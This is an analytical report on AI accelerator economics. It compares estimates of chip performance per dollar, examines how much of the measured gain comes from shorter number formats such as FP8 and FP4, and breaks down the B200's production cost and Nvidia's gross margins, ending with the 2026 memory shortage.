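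The criticism also covers an estimate by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, who found that the price of a given speed fell by about 24% a year. They combined laptop, desktop and data-centre GPUs and left out tensor cores. But a 24% fall in cost means 32% more speed per dollar, which is practically the same as the MIT group's own FP32 rate. The 24% may not be the fall in cost, because Baily and colleagues also report that speeds rose by 23% a year and prices fell by 1%. Together these imply 24% *more speed per dollar*, or a cost decline of about 20%.

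### Weighting chips by spending

A list of launches shows what was on sale, but buyers may spend most of their money on one or two products. In 2026, Epoch AI therefore estimated the performance per dollar of the chips that companies actually bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025:

performance per dollar in quarter Q = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

The sums cover 24 types of chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. unitsᵢ is the number of chips of type i sold in the quarter, and priceᵢ is the price of one chip. TPP, or "total processing performance", is a measure from American export rules that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the number format used. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second in FP8, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. Its FP16 rating gives almost the same result,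 because FP16 has half the speed and twice the bits.

The formula gives the average performance per dollar of all the chips, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. The calculation for the last quarter of 2025 follows, with the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 set to 1.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending (billion dollars) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
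| GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.3 |
| GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.6 |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.9 |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.6 |
| Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.8 |
| Total | | 60.12 | 139.8 |

The average dollar bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second of rated performance, 2.32 times as much as a dollar spent on an H100 (139.8 / 60.12). Weighting each row equally would raise the average to 2.96, because Google's and Amazon's chips, which Epoch AI prices at procurement cost, would count as much as Nvidia's.

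Repeating the calculation for earlier quarters shows when the improvement happened. The GB200 and GB300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came after the H100.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 2024 Q1 | 0.94 | 0% |
| 2024 Q3 | 1.03 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 47% |
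| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to all twelve quarters and found that average performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. By the end of 2025, growth had slowed again, to about 2.5% in the last quarter, or 10% a year.

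Average performance per dollar depends partly on which chips buyers choose. It fell slightly during 2023 because the mix of purchases shifted, even though every chip was at least as good value as before. In the third quarter of 2024, about a tenth of spending went to the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. The H20 offers less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and leaving it out would raise that quarter's average by 8%. It has little effect on the trend over the whole period, and a fit without it gives an improvement of 51% a year.

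### Comparing the estimates

The table converts the main estimates into the same units. The intervals are 95% for the 2022 analysis and 90% for the others.

| Estimate | Chips | Prices | More per dollar each year | Annual cost decline | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | GPUs, years up to 2017 | Partly market prices at the time | 21% | 17% | 3.6 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021, FP32 | From two older data sets | 33% (29–36%) | 25% | 2.5 years |
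| Same, best value each month | 57 GPUs | Same | 26% (22–31%) | 21% | 3.0 years |
| Same, used in AI research | 26 GPUs | Same | 40% (25–57%) | 28% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips, 2010–2023, FP32 | Launch prices or adjusted rents | 39% (27–54%) | 28% | 2.1 years |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-centre GPUs | One eighth of a server | 30% | 23% | 2.6 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP32 | 68 Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | Launch prices, not adjusted for inflation | 31% | 24% | 2.5 years |
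| Same, FP16 | Same | Same | 41% | 29% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025, weighted by spending | Estimated sale prices or procurement costs | 49% (36–66%) | 33% | 1.7 years |

Inflation explains part of the difference between the last two rows. The MIT group uses the dollar prices of each launch year, whereas Epoch AI converts spending into 2025 dollars with the consumer price index. When prices are rising, this conversion makes older chips more expensive relative to newer ones, which raises the measured rate of improvement. Without it, Epoch AI's figure would be 45% instead of 49%, four percentage points above the MIT group's 41% for Nvidia's GPUs. If consumer prices rose by 2.5% a year from 2007 to 2025, adjusting the MIT estimate for inflation would raise it to about 44%.

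The inflation-adjusted rate applies to spending forecasts in constant dollars. Using it with spending in current dollars would overstate how much computation the money buys, by about 3% after one year and 30% after ten at recent inflation rates.

The MIT group's FP16 and FP32 rates come from the same chips at the same prices, so the ten-point gap between them is due to the number format. For the same reason, the trend in Our World in Data's FP32 chart isn't directly comparable with the 2026 estimate, although the chart is based on Epoch AI's data.

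Weighting by spending changes the timing of an improvement more than its size. A regression on launch dates counts a new chip in full from the day of its release, while the spending-weighted series counts it only as buyers adopt it, which took about a year for Blackwell. The spending-weighted series also counts old products for as long as people buy them. It suits forecasts that turn a year's spending into computing power, while launch data are better for studying how fast engineers improve their designs.

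All the rates in the table except AI Impacts' rely on rated peak speeds, which can miss much of the gain on real tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while rated 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so each unit of rated speed supported about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Other kinds of work may have gained less. Tasks that depend on memory benefit less from faster arithmetic, and memory has improved slowly.

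### The weakness of the price data

Chip speeds come from specification sheets, but most data-centre chips have no public list price. Nvidia usually doesn't announce prices for its best GPUs, and large customers negotiate bulk orders that may include custom features. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the launch price of such a chip as largely theoretical. They gathered prices from hardware databases and other websites, and dropped a third of their GPUs because they found no price for them. Epoch AI's database of more than 180 AI chips takes launch prices from news coverage and price archives, but many are missing.

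The GPUs with missing prices aren't a random sample. In its 2022 analysis, Epoch AI also examined 1,848 GPUs with known speeds and found that those with known prices tended to be faster. The speed trend was almost the same in both groups, which is reassuring, but nobody can check whether the missing prices followed the same trend as the known ones.

Price estimates for the same chip can differ widely. ARK put the H100's price at $19,500 in 2022, while Epoch AI uses $30,000 for 2023, $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025. In Epoch AI's series, the H100's performance per dollar rises from 0.80 in early 2023 to 1.00 in late 2025. The chip did not change, so the whole gain comes from the assumed price cuts and general inflation. For other chips, Epoch AI uses a single price throughout, so its series misses any later discounts or increases.

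Errors of this size matter much less over long periods than over short ones. Suppose an analyst compares two chips and the newer one's price is off by 54%, the difference between $19,500 and $30,000. The error changes the yearly growth factor by 2.4% if the chips are 18 years apart, and by 15% if they are three years apart.

The 2026 estimate covers only three years, and most of its growth comes from two products. If Blackwell chips cost 10% more than Epoch AI assumes, a fit to its published table gives growth of 45% a year instead of 49%. A 10% error is quite possible, since their prices come from reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders.

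### How much twelve quarters can show

The 49% depends heavily on the time window. Fitting the same line to the quarterly averages for only 2023 and 2024 gives 19% a year, while fitting it to 2024 and 2025 gives 83%. A forecaster working at the start of 2025 would have concluded that progress was slow and missed a near doubling within the year.

The estimate also depends on how the data are summarized. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year, while comparing all the chips bought in 2023 with all those bought in 2025 gives 53%. The regression estimate falls between these because it uses every quarter, but a straight line fits the data poorly because the series is flat, then steep, then nearly flat again, as one would expect when buyers replace one product generation with the next.

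The published interval of 36% to 66% is probably too narrow. Epoch AI obtained it by resampling the quarters, which works best when each quarter adds independent evidence. But neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips at the same assumed prices, so the data contain only one large change, the switch to Blackwell.

Earlier generations differed widely in how much they improved on their predecessors. In Epoch AI's figures, the A100 of 2020 offered roughly eight to ten times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, partly because it had tensor cores, which the P100 lacked. In early 2023, the H100 offered only 27% more performance per dollar than the A100. The GB200 then offered nearly twice as much as the H100 did in late 2024. An estimate from a different three-year window could have been much higher or lower, depending on which of these transitions it included.

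A longer comparison gives some support to the 49% figure. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its 2016 launch price, which is also 49% a year over nine years. However, the comparison starts just before tensor cores appeared and ends just after a new generation arrived, and both dates make the improvement look faster. The 41% figure for Nvidia's GPUs since 2007 is based on many more chips and several product generations, and it lies within Epoch AI's interval. The recent data therefore do not establish that progress has accelerated from its long-run trend of about 40% a year.

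One more year of data could change the estimate considerably. A fit to the sixteen quarters would give 41% a year if average performance per dollar stayed at its late-2025 level throughout 2026, and 61% if it doubled again over the year.

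## How much of the gain comes from less precise arithmetic?

Growth rates for a fixed number format leave out one of the main ways chips got faster, which is by using shorter numbers. Since 2016, AI work has moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and now 4 bits, and each move raised the speed on the specification sheet. Whether a forecaster should count these gains depends on how well models work with shorter numbers and how many more bits can be cut.

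### Why fewer bits mean more speed

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a mantissa that holds its digits. To multiply two of them, a circuit combines every bit of one mantissa with every bit of the other, so its area grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length. FP32 mantissas have 24 bits and FP16 mantissas have 11, so an FP32 multiplier should need 4.8 times the area. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a conference talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, gives areas of 7,700 and 1,640 square micrometres on an older manufacturing process, a ratio of 4.7. FP16 multiplication also uses less than a third of the energy of FP32 multiplication.

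Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the number of bits usually only doubles a chip's rated speed. One reason is that the chip must carry the numbers to its arithmetic units, and the same wires carry only twice as many numbers when each is half as long. The GB300 is an exception, with a rated speed three times as high in FP4 as in FP8.

Matrix units raise speed by spreading a fixed energy overhead over more arithmetic. Dally estimates that a chip uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead takes 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. An instruction that multiplies small matrices uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic with the same overhead, so the overhead falls to about a fifth of the total.

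Sparsity support lets a chip skip zeros, but only if at least two of every four neighbouring entries are zero. It usually doubles speed, but on the GB300 it adds only a third to FP4 speed. Counting it raises Del Sozzo and colleagues' growth rates for speed per chip by about 10 percentage points, to 73% a year for 16-bit and 61% for FP32. The feature arrived in 2020 and gave a one-time doubling, so the higher rates would continue only if new chips could skip more zeros.

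### Huang's law

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2018 that GPUs had made simulations of molecules 25 times faster in five years, compared with ten times under Moore's law. He called this "a new law", according to The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on*. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* converts the 25-fold gain to a doubling time of about 1.1 years, or 90% growth a year. Huang's tenfold figure for Moore's law was high, since doubling every two years gives less than a sixfold gain in five years.

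The original example concerned a scientific program, but the name soon came to mean peak speed in AI arithmetic. A 2020 *Wall Street Journal* column that popularised the name cited a 317-fold gain between November 2012 and May 2020, or a doubling every 0.9 years.

In a 2023 talk, Dally extended this series to a thousandfold gain in ten years and divided that gain into four factors. The last column converts each factor to a yearly rate.

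| Source of the gain | Factor | Yearly gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats (FP32 to 8-bit) | 16 | 32% |
| Complex instructions, including matrix units | 12.5 | 29% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 10% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 7% |
| Product | 1,000 | 100% |

The factors multiply to exactly 1,000. This is close to the 1,015-fold rise in the talk's chart, from 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100. The chart compares the K20X's FP32 speed with the H100's 8-bit speed with sparsity. Without the gains from number formats and sparsity, the gain per chip is about 31-fold, or 41% a year.

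The total gain is more certain than how it divides among its sources. Halving the number of bits normally doubles rated speed, so going from 32 bits to 8 would raise it only fourfold. Dally's factor of 16 fits the rule that a multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits. If number formats account for only a factor of 4, instructions and manufacturing contributed a factor of 125 instead of 31, and much more of the progress came from better design.

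Complex instructions can't bring another gain as large, because overhead is already down to a fifth of the energy. Removing the remaining overhead would allow only about 27% more arithmetic for the same power.

Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, adds Nvidia's B200 and reports a 5,000-fold gain in speed over 12 years. Number formats now contribute a factor of 32 and manufacturing a factor of 3. Die size adds a new factor of 2, because the B200 joins two large dies. The five factors multiply to 4,800, close to the reported gain. Most of the step from the H100 to the B200 therefore came from FP4 and twice as much silicon, while manufacturing contributed a factor of only 1.2. Dally puts the gain in efficiency at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in speed.

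### Growth rates with and without the new formats

Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law mixes number formats. A version that Nvidia presented in 2024 compares the P100's 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 with the B200's 20,000 trillion in FP4 with sparsity. The implied growth rate of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years, is nearly twice the highest rate they find, which is 73% for FP16 with sparsity. They consider the mixed comparison questionable as a description of past progress and wrong as a basis for forecasts, because the number of bits can't keep shrinking.

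Their objection explains most of the difference. Halving the precision twice and using sparsity account for a factor of 8, so the B200's ordinary FP16 speed is about 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. With that speed, the same comparison gives growth of 84% a year. This is still above the group's long-run 62%, partly because the period starts with the last Nvidia generation before matrix units.

These rates are for speed alone. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect on cost in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, which compares the cost of storing AI-generated images with that of generating them again. Using Epoch AI's hardware data, they found that the price of a given FP16 speed fell by about 30% a year. The price fell by 41% a year when they rated each GPU in the shortest number format its matrix units support, because each new format caused a sudden drop.

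At these rates, computation per dollar grows 43% and 69% a year. The second growth factor is 1.19 times the first, equivalent to one extra doubling every four years. This matches the history of number formats, since Nvidia's GPUs went from 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 to 4-bit in 2024, two halvings in eight years. Zheng and colleagues used the slower rate for their projections.

### Comparing the H100 with the GB300

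Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format it uses, which is meant to remove the gain from less precise arithmetic. If halving the bits doubles the speed, as it usually does, the product stays the same.

The table compares the two chips without sparsity. The speeds come from Nvidia's H100 data sheet and its specifications for a rack of 72 GB300s. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $42,000 for a GB300, 1.63 times the H100's $26,000.

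| Measure | H100 | GB300 | Gain per chip | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, trillion FLOP/s | 989 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| FP8, trillion FLOP/s | 1,979 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Shortest format (FP8 and FP4), trillion FLOP/s | 1,979 | 15,000 | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| Speed × bits, trillion bit-operations per second | 15,800 | 60,000 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

The GB300 offers between 1.6 and 4.7 times the H100's performance per dollar, depending on the measure. Nvidia advertises it as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, but that figure compares the GB300's speed in FP4 with the H100's in FP8.

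The bit-width measure removes only part of FP4's effect here, because it uses each chip's best format. The GB300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, which raises the product of speed and bit width from 40,000 to 60,000. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* confirms that the chip has the same FP8 and 16-bit speeds as the older GB200 and improves only on FP4 and memory. At FP8 and 16-bit, a dollar buys about 12% less speed on a GB300 than on a GB200.

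The GB300's rating affects Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, because the GB300 received more than half of all spending in the last quarter. Rating the chip by its FP8 speed and leaving every other chip unchanged lowers the estimate to about 40% a year. That is almost the same as Del Sozzo and colleagues' long-run rate for FP16, so the apparent acceleration may come entirely from the GB300's unusually fast FP4 units.

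### Do models work in FP8 and FP4?

A shorter number format is a real gain for anyone whose model works equally well in it. Someone who trains in FP8 instead of FP16 gets more training from the same chip, and a trend measured in FP16 doesn't include that gain.

The evidence for FP8 is strong. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that models can be trained at low precision on trillions of tokens without losing accuracy. FP8 is now common enough that researchers judge FP4 against it.

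FP4 is harder because four bits can represent at most 16 different values. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, gives each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor so that the few available values cover the range each block needs. The scale factors bring the total to 4.5 bits per number, so NVFP4 reduces memory use by a factor of only about 1.8 compared with FP8. Nvidia reports that when finished models run in NVFP4, their accuracy is often within about 1% of FP8.

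In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 10 trillion tokens, once mostly in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed close to the FP8 model's, with a small gap late in training. The two models also scored similarly on most tests. Switching to higher precision for a small part of the training narrowed the gap in loss.

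How much low-precision training raises a model's loss depends heavily on the method. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares ten low-precision recipes with training in BF16, a 16-bit format, using a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens. The best recipe, which kept the model's last four blocks in BF16, ended with a loss 0.87% higher than full BF16 training. The gap was 1.34% for Nvidia's standard NVFP4 software and 6.5% for the worst recipe, which used a rival 4-bit format called MXFP4. Closing even a 1% gap may take much more than 1% extra training, because loss falls slowly as training gets longer.

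Results at this scale may not carry over to the largest models. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) covers medium-sized models and leaves larger production runs to future work. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes software for training on consumer GPUs, warns that low precision often works in short training runs but fails in longer or larger ones. FP8 speeds are therefore a reasonable basis for estimating today's training capacity, but using FP4 speeds is easier to justify for running models than for training them.

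### How many halvings remain?

A four-bit format can be halved only twice before each number is a single bit. If each halving doubles speed, as is usual, the total gain would be a factor of 4. Extending Zheng and colleagues' faster trend for ten years would require a factor of 5.5 from shorter formats, which would mean numbers of about 0.7 bits. A forecast to 2035 therefore cannot use the 41% decline throughout unless something else replaces the gains from shorter formats.

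The last halvings may also be worth less than the earlier ones. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) examines models whose weights, the parameters used in matrix multiplication, have very few bits. In its formula, a weight's usefulness, f(P), rises more and more slowly as its number of bits, P, increases. A memory of M bits holds M/P weights, so the best P is the one with the highest f(P)/P. The paper concludes that, for a fixed memory size, developers should use the lowest stable precision and add more weights.

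This saves memory, but the extra weights require extra operations, which offset part of any gain in speed. Weights with few bits also don't guarantee fast arithmetic, because the numbers they multiply may need more bits.

Dally nevertheless expects Huang's law to continue, according to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* on Nvidia's blog. He proposes making better use of the same number of bits. For example, a 4-bit format that spaces its values logarithmically has a maximum rounding error of 9%, compared with 33% for 4-bit integers. He also proposes skipping more zeros and moving data more efficiently. The Chip Letter more cautiously expects AI hardware to keep improving faster than Moore's law, but at a declining rate.

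### Memory bandwidth

Arithmetic units can only work on data that has reached them, and memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory per second, has improved much less than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and by 5.6% a year for the fastest GPU of each year. At these rates, bandwidth per dollar takes 9 to 13 years to double, compared with two years for FP16 speed. Bandwidth itself grew 22.6% a year, but rising prices offset most of the gain.

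Memory bandwidth limits speed most when a model generates text. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, so it must perform about 590 operations per byte read to reach its peak speed. Generating one token for one user takes about two operations per weight, and each FP8 weight occupies one byte, so the chip would run at about 0.3% of its peak.

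Operators avoid this by serving many users at once, so each weight they load is used for all of them. An H100 needs about 300 simultaneous users to reach its FP8 peak, even if it reads only the weights. A GB300 needs more than 500 in FP4, because arithmetic speed increased more than memory bandwidth between the two chips.

Shorter formats help with text generation even if the arithmetic gets no faster, because a chip that reads 4.5 bits per weight instead of 8 can load 1.8 times as many weights per second. The bit-width measure leaves out this faster loading, which can be the main reason to use FP4.

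### Rated and measured speed

Rated peaks are also based on a clock speed that a chip can sustain only briefly before exceeding its power and heat limits. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, gives measured speeds for training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. The last column shows these speeds divided by the rated speeds without sparsity.

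| Chip and format | Measured speed, trillion FLOP/s | Share of rated peak |
|---|---|---|
| H100, FP8 | 368 | 19% |
| GB200, BF16 | 857 | 34% |
| GB200, FP8 | 1,048 | 21% |
| GB300, FP8 | 1,233 | 25% |

These shares are well below the 41% that Meta achieved with Llama 3 405B, mainly because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks. It uses 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters per token. This makes its matrices smaller, leaves some subnetworks idle while others are overloaded, and requires the chips to exchange more data. Without optimisation, this exchange can take up to 60% of training time.

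On the GB200, FP8 doubles the rated speed but makes training only 22% faster. Faster matrix units shorten only the part of the work they perform. If matrix multiplication takes a share p of the time and becomes twice as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/2)

Nvidia's engineers found that matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the time for Llama 3 405B, but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3. The formula gives a speed-up of about 1.54 times for Llama 3 405B and at most 1.33 times for DeepSeek-V3, not counting any time spent converting numbers between formats.

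Rated speed can also understate progress. In training DeepSeek-V3, the GB300 was 3.4 times as fast as the H100, although its FP8 rating is only 2.5 times as high. At Epoch AI's prices, the GB300 delivered 2.1 times as much training per dollar, compared with 1.6 times by FP8 rating and 2.3 times by the bit-width measure. However, it delivered only about 4% more training per dollar than the GB200 in this test, compared with 32% more by the bit-width measure.

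## What does an AI chip cost to make, and who takes the profit?

Manufacturing accounts for about a fifth of the price of a leading AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs $6,400 to make, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300, and sells for $30,000 to $40,000. Nvidia keeps most of the difference. But memory makes up nearly half of the production cost, and a memory shortage in 2026 raised Nvidia's costs and shifted part of the profit to memory makers.

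### The parts of a B200

| Item | Estimated cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% |

Epoch AI gives the first four figures and the total, and the $500 is the remainder.

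TSMC makes the logic dies on round silicon wafers 300 mm across, which Epoch AI prices at $17,000 each. A B200 die measures about 800 mm², so roughly 64 complete dies fit on a wafer. Some have defects, and Epoch AI considers a yield of 60% most likely. The cost of a working die is then

$17,000 ÷ (64 × 0.60) ≈ $443

and two dies cost about $890. At the lowest yield Epoch AI considers, 40%, the pair would cost about $1,330, and at the highest, 70%, about $760.

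Epoch AI assumes that memory costs $14 to $17 per gigabyte, most likely $15. At $15, 192 gigabytes cost $2,880. Each buyer negotiates its own price, which depends on the volume and length of the contract.

Packaging joins the dies and the memory stacks with tiny silicon bridges. TSMC doesn't publish a price for this, so Epoch AI starts from the company's revenue. It estimates how much comes from this type of packaging, assigns Nvidia a share based on its 63–70% of capacity, and raises that share by up to 30% because Nvidia's packages are large and complex. The result is roughly $5 billion, or $1,100 for each of 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips.

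When a finished package fails its test, Nvidia loses the dies and memory inside it. If a share y of packages pass, the loss per working chip is

(cost of dies + cost of memory) × (1/y − 1)

The dies and memory cost $3,800 together, so a loss of $1,000 corresponds to a pass rate of about 79%. Epoch AI considers pass rates from 65% to 95%. The loss is one of the least certain cost items, with a range of $420 to $1,700.

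These losses make the total more sensitive to memory prices. At a pass rate of 79%, Nvidia has to buy $1.26 worth of memory for every dollar's worth that ends up in a working chip. A 50% rise in memory prices would add about $1,830, or 29%, to the cost of a B200, while the same rise in wafer prices would add about $570, or 9%.

At a cost of $6,400, the chip's gross margin is 79% if it sells for $30,000 and 84% if it sells for $40,000. Across the full ranges of cost and price, the margin runs from 76% to 86%.

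### The H100 for comparison

The H100 was probably even more profitable per dollar of sales. Patel, Xie and Tseng (2024), in *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200*, put its gross margin above 85%. At that margin, and at the 2024 price of $28,000 that Epoch AI uses, the chip would have cost less than $4,200 to make.

Applying the B200's component prices to the H100 gives a similar figure. The H100 has one die, about the same size as a B200 die, and 80 GB of memory. Together these would cost about $1,650, or $2,080 after packaging losses. Adding the B200's full packaging and assembly costs brings the total to $3,700. This is probably a little high, because the H100's package is smaller and simpler.

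The B200 costs about 70% more to make than the H100, but its typical price of about $32,000 is only 14% higher. As Patel and colleagues explain, Blackwell was the first generation of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs to stay on the previous generation's manufacturing process. Nvidia could not rely on smaller transistors, so it doubled the amount of silicon.

### Nvidia's reported margins

Nvidia publishes a gross margin for the whole company every quarter. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 mostly covers calendar year 2025.

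| Period | End of period | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | January 2023 | 56.9% |
| Fiscal 2024 | January 2024 | 72.7% |
| Fiscal 2025 | January 2025 | 75.0% |
| Fiscal 2026 | January 2026 | 71.1% |
| Q1 fiscal 2026 | April 2025 | 60.5% |
| Q2 fiscal 2026 | July 2025 | 72.4% |
| Q3 fiscal 2026 | October 2025 | 73.4% |
| Q4 fiscal 2026 | January 2026 | 75.0% |
| Q1 fiscal 2027 | April 2026 | 74.9% |
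| Q2 fiscal 2027 | July 2026 | 75.0% |
| Q3 fiscal 2027 | October 2026 | 74.8% |
| Q4 fiscal 2027 (forecast) | January 2027 | 71–72% |
| Fiscal 2028 (forecast) | January 2028 | 72–73% |

Nvidia's margin rose by 16 percentage points in fiscal 2024, when its data-centre revenue more than tripled. Write-downs of unsold stock had lowered the margin in fiscal 2023, which made the rise larger.

Nvidia's margin was low in early fiscal 2026 mainly because of a $4.5 billion charge, not the cost of making chips. The company took the charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use after the American government restricted exports of the H20, a weakened chip for China. The accounts in Nvidia (2026) imply that the quarter's margin would otherwise have been about 71%. GamesBeat's *Nvidia has another earnings blowout for Q4 with revenues of $68.1B* gives a full-year margin of 71.1%, which would have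 been about two points higher without the charge. In the quarter after the charge, Nvidia recovered $180 million of it, which raised that quarter's margin by 0.4 points.

The forecast decline in margins reflects higher production costs. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, blamed "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices had risen more than the company expected. She expected margins to reach their lowest point in the quarter ending January 2027, then recover slightly as Nvidia's own price increases took effect.

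Kress also forecast a 74% margin for the quarter ending October 2026, but Nvidia reported 74.8%, so its guidance may be cautious. The company still kept its 71–72% forecast for the following quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

If Nvidia's margin falls from 75% to 71.5%, its costs per $100 of sales rise from $25 to $28.50, or 14%. If memory makes up two fifths of Nvidia's costs, a 35% rise in memory prices would explain that increase. The actual rise in memory prices could be larger, since newer products and higher selling prices also affect the margin.

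### Why the company's margin is lower than the chip's

The estimated margin on a B200 is around 80%, about five points above Nvidia's reported margin. Lower margins on gaming and other products explain only a small part of the gap. S&P Global (2026) puts the gross margin on gaming at 58.5% for the quarter ending July 2026. Nvidia's sales outside data centres were $7.2 billion of its $96.2 billion total that quarter. If all of those sales had the gaming margin, the margin on data-centre products would be 76.3%, only 1.3 points above the company-wide margin.

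Most of the gap must therefore come from the data-centre business itself. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in servers and racks, along with central processors, switches, cables and cooling equipment. Epoch AI thinks these other parts probably earn lower margins. Suppose a B200 costs Nvidia $6,400 and sells for $32,000, a margin of 80%, and the equipment sold with it costs $4,000 and sells for $10,000, a margin of 60%. Together they cost $10,400 and sell for $42,000, a margin of about 75%.

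A shift in product mix can change Nvidia's margin even if the cost and price of each chip stay the same. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, makes this point about the slight decline in margin in the latest quarter.

Neither figure includes research and development. Epoch AI estimates the cost of manufacturing one more chip of an existing design, which excludes design work because that costs the same however many chips Nvidia makes. Gross margin excludes research and development because they are operating expenses.

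Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research in the quarter ending July 2026, or 7.3% of revenue. Subtracting this spending would lower its margin from 75.0% to 67.6%. A proportional share would add about $2,300 to the cost of making a chip that sells for $32,000, which is more than the logic dies and packaging cost combined.

### What the other companies earn

Nvidia's competitors and suppliers have had lower gross margins. AMD, its main rival in GPUs, reported 49% for 2024, although that figure also covers its processors for personal computers and servers. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, reported 56% for the same year. TSMC's cost of sales includes depreciation on its factories and machines, while Nvidia owns no chip factories.

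Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs and supplies the finished chips. Broadcom doesn't publish its gross margin on these chips, but Epoch AI assumes it was 55–70% in fiscal 2023 and 50–65% after that. Epoch AI lowered both ranges in January 2026 after experts commented on its estimates.

At those later margins, Google pays between 2 and 2.9 times the production cost of a TPU, while a buyer of Nvidia's B200 pays about five times. A chip that costs $6,400 to make would cost Google between $12,800 and $18,300, compared with $32,000 from Nvidia. Google's full saving is smaller because it also pays for its own share of the design work.

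Memory makers' margins vary much more, because factories take years to build and prices swing as the market moves between shortage and surplus. Micron's gross margin was 22% in fiscal 2024 and 40% in fiscal 2025, and it reached 56% in the quarter ending November 2025. SK Hynix reported an operating margin, which also subtracts research and other overheads, of 35% for 2024 and 49% for 2025.

These margins give a rough idea of how the gross profit on a $32,000 B200 is divided. Nvidia earns $25,600. If TSMC keeps 56% of what it receives for dies and packaging, it earns about $1,250. If memory makers keep half of what they receive, they earn about $1,830. Nvidia would then earn 89% of the combined gross profit of Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers.

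### The memory shortage of 2026

AI companies' own demand caused much of the shortage. Data centres need HBM for AI chips and ordinary memory for the processors beside them, and manufacturers could not expand fast enough to supply data centres as well as their other customers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that chip makers were prioritising AI products, and that analysts thought Nvidia might not release a new gaming GPU that year.

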